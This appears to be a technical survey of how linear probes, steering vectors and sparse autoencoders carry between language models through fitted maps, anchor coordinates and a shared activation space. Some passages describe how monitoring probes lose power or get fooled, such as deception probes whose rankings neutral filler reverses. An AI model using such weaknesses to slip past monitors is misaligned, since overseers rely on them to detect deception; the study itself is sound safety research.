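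The shortcut also makes a weakness of neutral text easier to see. If the text contains no harmful requests, a harm probe's scores vary for other reasons, such as how often an article mentions crime. The regression learns to predict that variation, and the same weights may not pick out harmful requests.

### Which errors in the map matter

No fitted map is exact. Let e be its residual, the part of A's activation that it gets wrong:

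e(x) = h_A(x) − M h_B(x) − c

Repeating the derivation of the probe law with this extra term gives

source score − carried score = w·e(x)

So only the part of the residual that lies along w affects the probe, however large the rest is.

A map with a poor overall fit can therefore preserve a probe perfectly. Suppose A's activations have 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, and the probe reads only the first. A map that predicts the first coordinate exactly and replaces the other 999 with their averages has an R² of 0.001, but the carried probe gives every input its original score. A second map predicts the other 999 exactly and replaces the first with its average. Its R² is 0.999, but the carried probe gives all inputs the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

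Real maps can show a similar mismatch. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the carried probes kept at least 81% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC, even though the maps explained less than half of the variance in activations on the classified texts. Lenc and Vedaldi compared two ways of fitting a map that corrects for upside-down images in AlexNet. In the deeper layers, the map trained to reproduce the activations had the smaller reconstruction error, but the map trained on classification led to far fewer wrong labels.

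*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) gives one reason why a large residual can be harmless. At layer 8, Procrustes rotations between models of different languages left a residual with a norm 0.79 to 0.93 times that of the target activations. But 93% of the residual lay outside the ten directions along which the target's activations varied most, and replacing the rotation with an affine map or a small neural network did not improve retrieval of matching texts. The paper concludes that the residual lies mostly where it has little effect. That may be true for retrieval, but it is less safe to assume for probes. Many probes give extra weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary little, because the classes are easier to separate there, and the rotation can fit those directions badly.

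The effect on a probe also depends on how w·e varies across inputs. A constant error leaves the ranking intact, but one that differs systematically between positive and negative examples can destroy it. On the text used for fitting, least squares gives the carried scores only the share of the source scores' variance that the map explains. If that share is 0.25, the standard deviation halves. A threshold two standard deviations above the average on A is then four above it on B, and if the scores are normally distributed, the share of inputs that raise an alarm falls from 2.3% to about 0.003%. A carried probe therefore generally needs a new threshold.

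A better check than R² for the whole activation is to compare w·h_A with its prediction from h_B on held-out text similar to the text the probe will be used on. This requires both models but no labels. It measures how well the carried probe reproduces the old probe's outputs, not whether those outputs were correct.

### Transfers between models of one family

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2-2B and 9B. Both models in each pair have the same tokenizer and come from the same family. Instead of solving two separate regressions, they used gradient descent to train two affine maps together, T↑ from the smaller model A to the larger model B and T↓ in the other direction. The loss for each token is

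‖T↑(h_A) − h_B‖² + ‖T↓(h_B) − h_A‖² + α‖T↓(T↑(h_A)) − h_A‖² + α‖T↑(T↓(h_B)) − h_B‖²

with each term averaged over the coordinates. The first two terms measure how well each map reproduces the other model's activations. The last two are the inversion penalty, which is large if an activation mapped across and back doesn't return to where it started. The round trip from B can't be exact in general, because A has fewer dimensions. Chen and colleagues tried several values of α and settled on 1. They found that the penalty made the maps work better inside the models, but a single probe doesn't obviously benefit. Plain least squares already gives the smallest average squared score error on the fitting text, so the penalty can only help a probe by making the map more accurate on new text.

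Each map was tested by running the first part of one model, mapping its activation at a middle layer, and running the rest of the other model on the result. This stitched model was scored by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, so lower is better. The percentages compare each stitched model with the model that supplies its later layers.

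| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models, which seems generous. Stitching Gemma-2-2B into 9B gives a cross-entropy 0.92 higher than the 9B model's, so the probability it assigns to the correct token is, on a geometric average, about 40% of what the 9B model assigns. Every stitched model also has a higher loss than either of the models it combines, though GPT-2 small into medium is only 0.01 worse than GPT-2 small. The maps clearly preserve a lot of information, since an arbitrary connection would do far worse, but they lose some that the later layers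 need.

The loss rose less on round trips. Mapping the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space and back raised it by less than 1% in all three pairs, while the opposite round trip raised it by 1.4% to 13%. Because the inversion penalty trains the maps to do this, the result is better evidence of how much information survives than of whether the other model can use it.

Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M on eight two-class datasets. Without retraining, probes trained on the smaller model's full activations reached about the same average accuracy as native probes. They also tested sparse probes, which read only 1 to 50 features of a sparse autoencoder. Without retraining, these did significantly better than chance on most datasets but poorly on those about programming and human languages. Retraining the probes on the same carried features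 brought performance almost back to the native level, including on the language datasets. The features therefore still contained the information, and at least part of the failure came from the old weights and threshold. The GPT-2 pair gave similar results. The models in both pairs are small by current standards, and sharing a family and a tokenizer makes transfer easier, so these experiments don't show how well a probe would carry to a model from another family.

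The steering results were less even. They computed vectors that make Gemma answer in a given language and carried them from the 2B model to the 9B one. The carried German vector produced German answers 83% of the time, against 85% for the 9B model's native vector, but the carried Greek vector worked only 4% of the time, against 87%. For French, the carried vector did much better than the native one, 69% against 9%, so the native vector isn't always a good baseline. Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in the web text used to fit the maps, which would be expected if the maps are less accurate along directions that rarely vary in that text.

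Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, where special tokens mark whose turn it is, and web text lacks those tokens. The same could happen to a probe that reads a chat model at one of those positions, so the fitting text should include the special tokens.

They also carried whole sparse autoencoders. To use A's SAE on B, one maps B's activation down to A, applies the SAE (which computes z = ReLU(Eh + c), then Dz + d), and maps the result back up. If T↓ has matrix M↓ and constant u↓, and T↑ has matrix M↑ and constant u↑, the three steps combine into a new SAE for B:

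E′ = EM↓, c′ = Eu↓ + c, D′ = M↑D, d′ = M↑d + u↑

Transferring an SAE uses both transfer laws. Each row of E detects a feature, as a probe does, so it transfers by the probe law. Each column of D is a direction that the SAE adds to the activation, so it transfers by the steering law.

The new SAE passes through A's narrower space, so however many features it has, it can read and write along only as many independent directions as A has dimensions. Partly for this reason, the carried SAEs left much more of the variance unexplained than the originals did, with the share rising from 0.21 to 0.42 for Gemma, from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2 and from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia. In the GPT-2 pair, features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

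The carried SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, training from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from random weights, even counting the computation used to fit the maps. Fitting the maps takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for a full SAE training run on the larger model. These figures exclude running the language models to collect activations and training the smaller model's SAE. Training the smaller SAE took 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than half of a full run on the larger model, so the method saves computation only for someone who already has the smaller SAE or wants both.

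## How well does a carried probe work in a model from another family?

Chen and colleagues carried probes only within one model family. There is no reason to expect models from different families to share coordinates, even when their widths match. Bakker and Louizos tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained probes on trivia questions at layer 25 of 32 in each model and applied them unchanged to the other. The average AUROC was 0.48, against 0.97 on the models the probes came from. A probe therefore needs a map between the two models' coordinates to work on such a pair.

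### Probes carried between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, by Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker, tests maps across families in detail. They carried probes from each of three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) to the other two, six ordered pairs in all. They fitted the ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts, chose the penalty on another 3,200, and excluded from the fit the texts that the probes had to classify.

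The probes detected either truthfulness or sentiment, using only the activation at the last token of the input. For truthfulness, the input was a question from TruthfulQA followed by one possible answer, and the probe classified the answer as true or false. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, each with lists of true and false answers. For sentiment, the input was the first 120 words of a Yelp review, and the probe classified the review as positive or not. About half of the questions and reviews were used to build the probes and the rest to test them.

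Each probe has a closed formula:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the same difference of class means that serves as a steering vector, Σ is the covariance of activations within each class, and λ controls how much Σ counts. The inverse gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot. In Gemma, this correction raises the AUROC for separating true from false answers from 0.60 with Δμ alone to 0.97. Native probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for both properties in all three models.

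The table gives the share of the native probe's above-chance AUROC that each carried probe kept, and the share of the native steering effect that a carried steering vector kept.

| Source → target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
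| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The carried probes kept 81–91%, or AUROCs of roughly 0.87 to 0.94. The map from Gemma to Qwen had the worst fit, explaining only 13% of the variance on the truthfulness texts, but the probe it carried from Qwen into Gemma still kept 88%.

These percentages overstate how well the carried probes work, because the native AUROCs are close to 1. When Sadeghi and Becker converted AUROC into the distance between the classes, d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the carried probes kept only 65–79% of that distance. The difference matters for a monitor. Suppose a native probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the carried one 0.90. The carried probe keeps 85% of the above-chance AUROC but only 68% of d′. If the scores are normally distributed and the threshold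 allows 1% false alarms, the native probe catches about 63% of the positive examples and the carried one about 30%.

A rotation did about as well as ridge regression in ten of the twelve cases. It did clearly worse for sentiment probes carried into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76% with a rotation and 86% and 91% with ridge regression. Sadeghi and Becker also used a little labelled data from the target model, because they picked λ by the target's own probing performance. This probably helped very little, because the best λ for each property differed between models by a factor of at most three once they scaled it to each model's variance.

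A third test used PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying popularity. The probe predicted whether a model would fail to answer correctly in six attempts. Carried probes kept 89–96% of the above-chance AUROC and 82–92% of d′. The labels came from each model's own answers, and the models agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer. A probe trained on which questions Llama couldn't answer still predicted which ones Qwen couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.945 for Qwen's own probe. Some of this may be because obscure questions are hard for every model.

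These results all come from three models. Every result shares its source or target with others, so a peculiarity of Gemma, for example, affects eight of the twelve entries for each kind of transfer. Twelve similar percentages are therefore much weaker evidence than similar results from twelve separate pairs of models would be.

### Why steering is a harder test

Sadeghi and Becker used the steering law to carry the steering vector Δμ to the target model, added it to the target's activations, and measured how far the model's preferences moved. For truthfulness, they compared the log-likelihood of the true answer with that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they compared positive words such as "great" with negative ones such as "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

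A strong enough push in almost any direction changes a model's output, so the vectors were compared at equal side effect. The side effect was measured as the change in next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences, and each vector's steering effect was taken at the strength where this change reached a small fixed limit. The carried vectors had 44–93% of the native effect, and in 11 of 12 cases they kept a smaller share of native performance than the corresponding probes. On the d′ scale, this held in 9 of 12 cases, and the exceptions were all in sentiment. On PopQA, vectors that make a model say "I don't know" kept 30–79% of their effect on uncertain errors.

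Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined a ratio of at least 0.8 as strong sharing and one below 0.5 as weak sharing. By these rules, the truthfulness transfer from Llama to Gemma is shared for probing only, and the two sentiment transfers into Qwen are shared for both probing and steering. The other nine are inconclusive because their steering ratios lie between the two thresholds. Every probe passed the 0.8 threshold on AUROC, though none would have passed it on d′. In practice, no pair could be judged to share neither use, because that verdict also required a map that fitted the classified texts at least 80% as well as neutral text, and the best map reached 67%. The results therefore show a tendency, in three models, for probes to transfer better than steering vectors, and Sadeghi and Becker present it that way.

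There are still good reasons to expect the tendency. A carried probe can use anything in the target model that correlates with the property, whether or not the model's later layers use it. A steering vector has to push along a direction that those layers respond to, and when side effects are held fixed, any part of the push in other directions weakens its effect. Suppose a carried vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the native one, and the rest of it disturbs unrelated predictions just as much without affecting truthfulness. It then delivers 60% of the native effect. The actual cosines were between 0.53 and 0.81 in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, sentiment vectors carried into Gemma, the cosines were −0.17 and −0.02, but the vectors kept 72% and 70% of the effect. Most of Gemma's own sentiment vector seems to lie along directions unrelated to sentiment, so a carried vector can work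 without resembling it.

Even within a single model, the direction that best detects truthfulness may not be the best one for steering it. When side effects were equal, the direction close to the best truthfulness probe shifted the answers only 21–64% as much as Δμ did. In Gemma, Δμ steers truthfulness well but hardly detects it.

Earlier studies judged carried vectors by the behaviour they produced and did not limit side effects of this kind. In 2025, Oozeer and colleagues carried steering vectors across families with affine maps and autoencoders. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025), Huang, Huang and colleagues reported that vectors carried between Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B worked about as well as native ones for eleven concepts. But in their main experiment they fitted each map by least squares on the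 same texts they used to compute the steering vector. When there are fewer texts than coordinates, a map without a penalty can fit the activations on those texts exactly. It then turns a vector that averages differences between the source's activations into the target's own vector, regardless of what the two models have in common.

Llama-2's own vector for survival instinct (a stated wish to avoid being shut down) raised the probability of the relevant answer from 33.86% to 60.00%. The vectors from Qwen2 and Llama-3.1 raised it to 59.95% and 59.97%.

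Huang and colleagues ran a fairer test by fitting the map on texts about a concept other than harm. The carried harm vectors then made 32–94% of the outputs harmful, with four of the six transfers below 45%. With maps fitted on texts about harm, the figure was 88–98%, and without steering it was 0–4%. The vectors still clearly affect outputs across families, but a large part of the original success depended on fitting the map to the concept.

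The loss in steering might also come from fitting maps on activations. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted theirs on directions for individual words instead. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. In 56 pairs of language models from different families, they fitted a rotation between the two models on the directions for 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotation kept 92% of the steering ability of an unrestricted linear map.

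The result compares two maps, so it doesn't show how close either came to a native vector. Making a model say "elephant" is also a more direct change to its output than making it prefer true answers. Still, the result suggests that a map fitted on what the later layers respond to could carry steering vectors better than one fitted on Wikipedia sentences. These word directions are gradients, which follow the probe law when coordinates change, so using them as steering vectors in another model makes sense only if the map is close to a rotation.

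A map that fits well doesn't guarantee that the second model can use what it receives. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tried to pass an intermediate reasoning state from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Their linear map fitted well, but the transfer failed, even though both models belong to the same family.

### Weaker results in smaller models

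A smaller experiment, which a newcomer to the field posted on an online forum in 2026, found much poorer transfer across families. It used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and maps fitted on general text. A probe for whether a news article is about sports reached 97% accuracy when carried from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B, against 98.6% for a native probe. A sentiment probe reached roughly 67–75%, against 86%. When the probes were carried from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the sports probe reached 71%, a toxicity probe 64%, and the sentiment probe about 50%, which is chance.

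The two experiments differ in nearly every choice that could matter:

| | Sadeghi and Becker | Forum experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8–12 billion parameters | 1–3 billion parameters |
| Transfers across families | Six ordered pairs | One, Gemma to Qwen |
| Layers | Same relative depth, chosen in advance | The pair with the highest CKA |
| Text for the map | 12,800 Wikipedia sentences and half-sentences | 10,000 general prompts |
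| Map | Full ridge map, penalty chosen on held-out text | Ridge and low-rank maps, choice of penalty not stated |
| Token position | Last token | Not stated |
| Score | AUROC | Accuracy |

The last row explains some of the gap. A carried probe that keeps its old threshold can rank examples well and still misclassify half of them. Even with the best possible threshold, the AUROCs in the larger models would correspond to accuracies of about 79–86%, assuming normally distributed scores and equally common classes. Those accuracies are much closer to 71% than an AUROC of 0.94 appears to be. Some of the gap is still unexplained unless the forum experiment's thresholds were badly off, and nobody has reported AUROCs for that pair.

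Small models of different families can have a useful linear map between them, so size alone may not explain why a probe transfers poorly. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) used least-squares maps to connect five models with activations of at most 2,048 numbers. Each map was fitted on only 128 texts. In 70–97% of cases, the mapped activation of a text was closer to the other model's activation of the same text than to its activations of 31 other texts, compared with 3% by chance. This doesn't show that a sentiment probe would have worked, because matching texts may require little more than their topic, which was also what transferred best in the forum experiment.

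Murphy and Brostow found that word directions in different model families became more similar as model size rose to about 1 billion parameters, and then the similarity levelled off. If probe transfer followed the same pattern, moving from 2 to 10 billion parameters would change little. This evidence is indirect, and no one has yet run the same probe-transfer protocol at both sizes.

The map's limited rank may also have mattered. A rank-32 map passes on only 32 independent directions, which may not include the probe's. Within the Llama family, the sports probe stayed near chance up to about rank 32 and reached 97% at rank 128. Between Gemma and Qwen, though, the sentiment and toxicity probes didn't improve as the rank rose to 256, so something other than rank must have hurt the transfer there.

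The choice of layer is harder to judge, since a high CKA doesn't show that a particular probe will transfer. Sadeghi and Becker found that native probes worked about equally well at every depth they tested from three-eighths upwards, with AUROCs varying by at most 0.04. But they fitted maps at only one depth, so the effect of depth on transfer is unknown.

They also tested token position only within models. When they took a probe built at the last token, applied it to every token and kept the highest score, its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. Performance could drop similarly when a map is fitted at one position and used at another.

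The forum experiment did vary the text used to fit the map. Fitting it on the task's own texts raised sentiment accuracy within the Llama family from 67% to 81%, which suggests that general text had limited accuracy. Between Gemma and Qwen, the same change lowered the sports probe's accuracy from 71% to 50%. More relevant text shouldn't make a map useless, so the experiment may have used too few texts for the number of weights, or there may have been a mistake in the procedure.

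The post also describes the map inconsistently, in one place as taking the target's activations into the source's space and in another as doing the reverse. Applying the wrong transfer law was enough to reduce probes carried into Gemma-3-12B to near chance, so a mix-up in the map's direction could explain the failure even if the models don't differ in any deeper way.

The six pairs of larger models are the better evidence because the procedure is clear and the results agree with each other. The simplest way to settle the disagreement would be to apply the same procedure to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and report both AUROC and accuracy.

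## Can many models share one coordinate system?

A fitted map connects only two models, so moving tools among several models takes a map for every pair. The alternative is to describe all the models' activations in one common set of coordinates. A probe that takes those coordinates as input can then run on any model whose activations can be converted into them. Researchers can convert a model's activations by comparing them with its activations on a fixed set of reference texts, or by training a shared space.

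### Coordinates from reference texts

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed coordinates that need no fitted map. One chooses N inputs a₁, …, a_N, called anchors, and runs them through every model. The relative representation of an input x is the list of cosine similarities between its activation and those of the anchors:

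r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_N))), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Every model produces N numbers, whatever its width, and the third number always compares the input with the third anchor.

If two anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), an input with activation (3, 4) has the relative representation (0.6, 0.8), which lists its cosines with the anchors. Rotating all activations by 90 degrees, so that (p, q) becomes (−q, p), and then doubling them moves the input to (−8, 6) and the anchors to (0, 2) and (−2, 0). The cosines are still 12/20 = 0.6 and 16/20 = 0.8. Rotations and reflections preserve angles, and the cosine divides out any overall change in length.

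A general affine change doesn't preserve angles. Doubling only the first coordinate moves the input to (6, 4) and the first anchor to (2, 0), which changes the relative representation to (0.83, 0.55). The input is now more similar to the first anchor than to the second, whereas before it was more similar to the second. Adding (1, 0) to the original activations also changes the relative representation, to (0.71, 1). Subtracting the average anchor activation first would remove the effect of the shift, but not the effect of the stretch.

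Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on four text encoders, which turn text into vectors. They trained a classifier on one encoder's relative representations and applied it to another's. On TREC, which sorts questions by type, the average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 76, compared with 88 when the encoder stayed the same. Classifiers trained on ordinary activations scored 21 after the switch. They also tested transfer between languages, using a separate encoder for each language and translated product reviews as anchors. A classifier trained on English reviews scored 90 on English, 83 on Spanish and 66 on Japanese.

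A later comparison was much less favourable to relative representations. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) used the same anchors either to compute relative representations or to fit a direct map between two encoders. On TREC, classifiers scored 0.36 with relative representations, 0.82 with an affine map and 0.87 with their original encoder. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, the scores were 0.16, 0.66 and 0.78. This test used more encoders and a different kind of classifier, which may be why relative representations did so much worse on TREC than in 2022.

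Both methods used the same anchors, so the fitted maps made better use of them. Stretching can't fully explain this, because a plain rotation between unit-length activations still scored 0.77 on TREC. One possible reason is that text encoders put most activations within a narrow range of angles, so the cosines differ little between inputs and small mismatches between encoders matter more. Anchors are convenient for adding a model quickly, but anyone who can run both models on the anchors can also fit a map, which is probably worth trying first.

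### Anchor-based probes across model families

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) applied centred anchor coordinates to five families of instruction-tuned language models, using 300 prompts from standard benchmarks as anchors. For each of ten properties, they trained a probe on four models' coordinates and applied it unchanged to the fifth. When the fifth model was from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi family, the AUROC averaged 0.95. It was lower for Gemma, at 0.80 for harmful requests, 0.61 for sentiment and 0.56 for science questions.

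The average of 0.95 is inflated because, for several properties, the positive and negative examples came from different datasets. The toxicity probe, for instance, had to separate toxic online comments from news articles, which it could do without detecting toxicity. Tests in which both classes came from one dataset are more informative. In the same four families, the average was 0.95 for harmful requests, 0.88 for sentiment and 0.77 for telling anger from joy. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer by how well its labelled directions agreed with those of the other models, so the held-out model's labels influenced the choice of layer, though not the probe's weights.

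Gemma's poor results may come from the coordinates rather than from missing information in the model. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, ridge maps transferred probes well to a later Gemma model, while rotations did clearly worse for sentiment. That would make sense if Gemma stretches some directions more than other models do, since a ridge map can correct for stretching and cosines can't. But the two experiments used different versions of Gemma, so this is only a plausible explanation.

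*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used 48 neutral anchors to transfer deception probes between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once under a role-play instruction that led it to give a false answer. Probes trained on one model and applied to another had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98, averaging 0.93.

The prompts for lying were longer than the honest ones, so the probes may have detected length rather than deception. To test this, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler. AUROC stayed at 0.87 to 0.90 for transfers between Qwen and SmolLM2, but transfers involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe scored almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma suspects that the filler itself disturbed Phi-3, because it changed Phi-3's activations much more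 than the other models', but treats the case as unresolved. Whatever the cause, a probe isn't usable as a monitor on a model if neutral filler can reverse its ranking of honest answers and lies.

Nyoma also trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on lies told in a bluffing game, and vice versa. When both the format and the model family changed, the average AUROC was 0.82, so the wording of the role-play prompt can't fully explain the probes' performance. But the prompts in both formats asked the model to mislead, so the probes could still be detecting that request rather than the lie.

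### Writing a probe as a sum of examples

A linear probe on relative representations gives each anchor a weight cᵢ. Its score, apart from an offset, is

Σ cᵢ cos(h(x), h(aᵢ)) = u·h(x) / ‖h(x)‖, with u = Σ cᵢ h(aᵢ) / ‖h(aᵢ)‖

The probe's direction u is thus a weighted sum of the anchors' activations. Moving the probe to another model means keeping the weights and substituting that model's activations for the same anchors.

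Leask and Al Moubayed reach a similar form by starting with an ordinary linear probe and rewriting its direction as a weighted sum of as few as 10 activations, while maintaining its performance on the task. They also report that these probes are invariant to affine changes of the activations.

To see where such invariance can come from, let every activation h become Ah + k, where A is an invertible matrix. The weighted sum Σ cᵢhᵢ becomes

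A(Σ cᵢhᵢ) + (Σ cᵢ)k

If the weights add up to zero, as in "one example minus another", the constant cancels and the new sum is A times the old one. The same texts and weights therefore give the corresponding direction in the new space, without anyone having to know A. This sum follows the steering law, but a probe has to follow the probe law. One way to get a vector that does is to multiply the sum by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix C. Since C becomes ACAᵀ, the vector w = C⁻¹ Σ cᵢhᵢ becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, as the probe law requires.

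The four requests in the earlier rotation example show why the correction matters. In model A, subtracting the harmless English request from the harmful English one gives the direction (2, 0), which separates harmful from harmless perfectly. If each point (p, q) moves to (p + 3q, q), the subtraction still gives (2, 0), but the harmful French request, at (−2, −1), scores −4, while the harmless English one, at (2, 1), scores 4. The covariance matrix is now [[10, 3], [3, 1]], and multiplying the direction by its inverse gives the weights (2, −6), which score both harmful requests at 2 and both harmless ones at −2.

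Estimating the covariance takes only unlabelled text from the target model. But the invariance is exact only if an invertible affine map connects the two models exactly, which isn't the case for separately trained models. Leask and Al Moubayed studied a more favourable case, a base model and its fine-tuned version, and found that when the base model's probe works poorly after fine-tuning, a simple transformation of part of the space is sometimes partly responsible.

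### The Universal Activation Bus

Kim and colleagues, who include both authors of the five-family anchor study, trained a shared space with 3,072 dimensions and called it the Universal Activation Bus. Each model m has an encoder E into the shared space and a decoder D back out:

E_m(h) = Φ_in(P_m N_m(h)) and D_m(z) = N_m⁻¹(R_m Φ_out(z))

N_m standardises and whitens the activations, which removes most of the correlations between coordinates and gives different directions similar variance. This removes much of the stretching that cosine similarity doesn't account for. Each model has its own pair of linear adapters, P_m and R_m, and all the models share the two small networks Φ_in and Φ_out.

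The training loss has three parts:

L = L_self + L_cross + 0.1 L_match

L_self is the squared error after an activation goes into the shared space and back to its own model. L_cross is the squared error when one model's activation enters the space and another model's decoder tries to reproduce that second model's activation for the same text. Both errors use the normalised activations. L_match rewards the encoders for placing the same text in the same position. For text xᵢ in a batch and models m and n, it is

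−log [ exp(cos(z_m(xᵢ), z_n(xᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z_m(xᵢ), z_n(xⱼ))/τ) ]

where τ = 0.07 and the sum runs over all texts in the batch. The loss is small when xᵢ is much closer to its own counterpart than to any other text.

Kim and colleagues trained the space on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, using 1.4 million matched positions in web text, instructions, code and mathematics. They then froze everything and trained only a new adapter pair to add OLMo-2-7B. This stage minimises L_self for the new model plus ‖z_new(x) − z̄(x)‖², where z̄(x) is the average of the four source models' encodings of x. It needs no labels, and 10,000 matched positions worked almost as well as 100,000 for finding the same text in another model.

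The number of maps saved by using a shared coordinate system, rather than fitting a map for every pair of models, grows quickly with the number of models. The table counts linear maps in both directions.

| Scheme | Maps for n models | 5 models | 20 models | To add one model to n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A map for every ordered pair | n(n − 1) | 20 | 380 | 2n |
| Maps to and from one hub model | 2(n − 1) | 8 | 38 | 2 |
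| Universal Activation Bus | 2n, plus two shared networks | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Anchors | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simpler alternative, shown in the second row, is to choose one model as a hub and route everything through it, which saves just as much. A trained space could still be better because it draws on several models, while a hub passes on only what one model represents. The evidence for this advantage is slight. The round trip preserved 0.71 of the variance in OLMo's normalised activations with two source models and 0.73 with four. Transferring a single probe from one model to all the others takes only n − 1 maps, even without a hub.

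Kim and colleagues screened models before training the shared coordinate system. They fitted a ridge map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and measured how often the closest of 4,096 Llama activations to a mapped activation was the one for the same text. The four models that joined Llama scored about 99%. Kim and colleagues excluded Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B, which all scored below 5%. In separate runs, they left each of the five main models out of the initial training and added it afterwards, and every one joined successfully. Ten further checkpoints from the source models' families also joined. But the five main models were Llama and the four that had passed the screen, so these tests don't show whether a model that fails the screen could join.

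A model that fails the screen may still be able to share probes. Mistral-7B failed it, yet probes carried to a Mistral-7B model in Kim and Han's anchor experiment had an average AUROC of 0.96. Finding one text among thousands requires many directions to match, while a probe needs only one. The screen also used the same ridge penalty for every candidate. Some maps did worse on new text than predicting the average activation would have, and a stronger penalty would largely have prevented this.

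### Probes and sparse autoencoders on the bus

Kim and colleagues trained one probe per property on the four source models' shared encodings and applied it unchanged to OLMo. Across nine properties, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the source models, where native probes averaged 0.963. Only the OLMo figure measures transfer, and there is no native OLMo probe to compare it with. Many of the properties were also the easy ones from the anchor study, whose classes came from different datasets. The weakest result on OLMo was for social bias, at 0.853, compared with 0.956 to 0.988 on the source models. Measured by d′, the social bias classes were only about half as far apart on OLMo as on the source models.

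The shared probes did better on a test that depends on more than ranking. A single classifier correctly identified which of the nine kinds of text an encoding came from 95% of the time on OLMo, within the range for the source models. A shift in OLMo's scores for one kind of text relative to the others would have caused errors. This result is a good sign for reusing thresholds, though Kim and colleagues did not report false alarm rates.

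They also trained one sparse autoencoder, with 32,768 features of which 32 are active at a time, on the shared encodings of the four source models. For the same text, two models had about 24 of their 32 active features in common, an overlap of about 0.6 (shared features divided by all features active in either model). Pairs that included OLMo overlapped just as much.

The shared autoencoder reconstructs activations less faithfully than native autoencoders, which are trained on each model separately. When Kim and colleagues replaced a model's activation with the shared autoencoder's reconstruction, next-token cross-entropy rose by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for native autoencoders. The shared autoencoder adds two to six times as much loss as a native one. Kim and colleagues describe this as keeping 94–99% of the native utility, but their baseline is replacing the activation with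 zeros, which raises the loss by 4.5 to 8.7, so almost any sensible reconstruction would score well.

### Interpreters that describe activations in words

Natural-language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, consist of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Developers train each autoencoder for one layer of one model. Kim and colleagues connected Qwen2.5-7B to the bus, translated the other models' activations into Qwen2.5's space, and applied Qwen2.5's released verbaliser to them without modifying it.

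To measure how much survived, they trained a text classifier to recognise the nine kinds of text from descriptions of Qwen2.5's own activations. It was right 95% of the time on those descriptions, 88–94% on descriptions from the four source models, and 85% on OLMo's. The classifier mostly needs a description to convey the general type of text, so its accuracy is only weak evidence that the details are correct.

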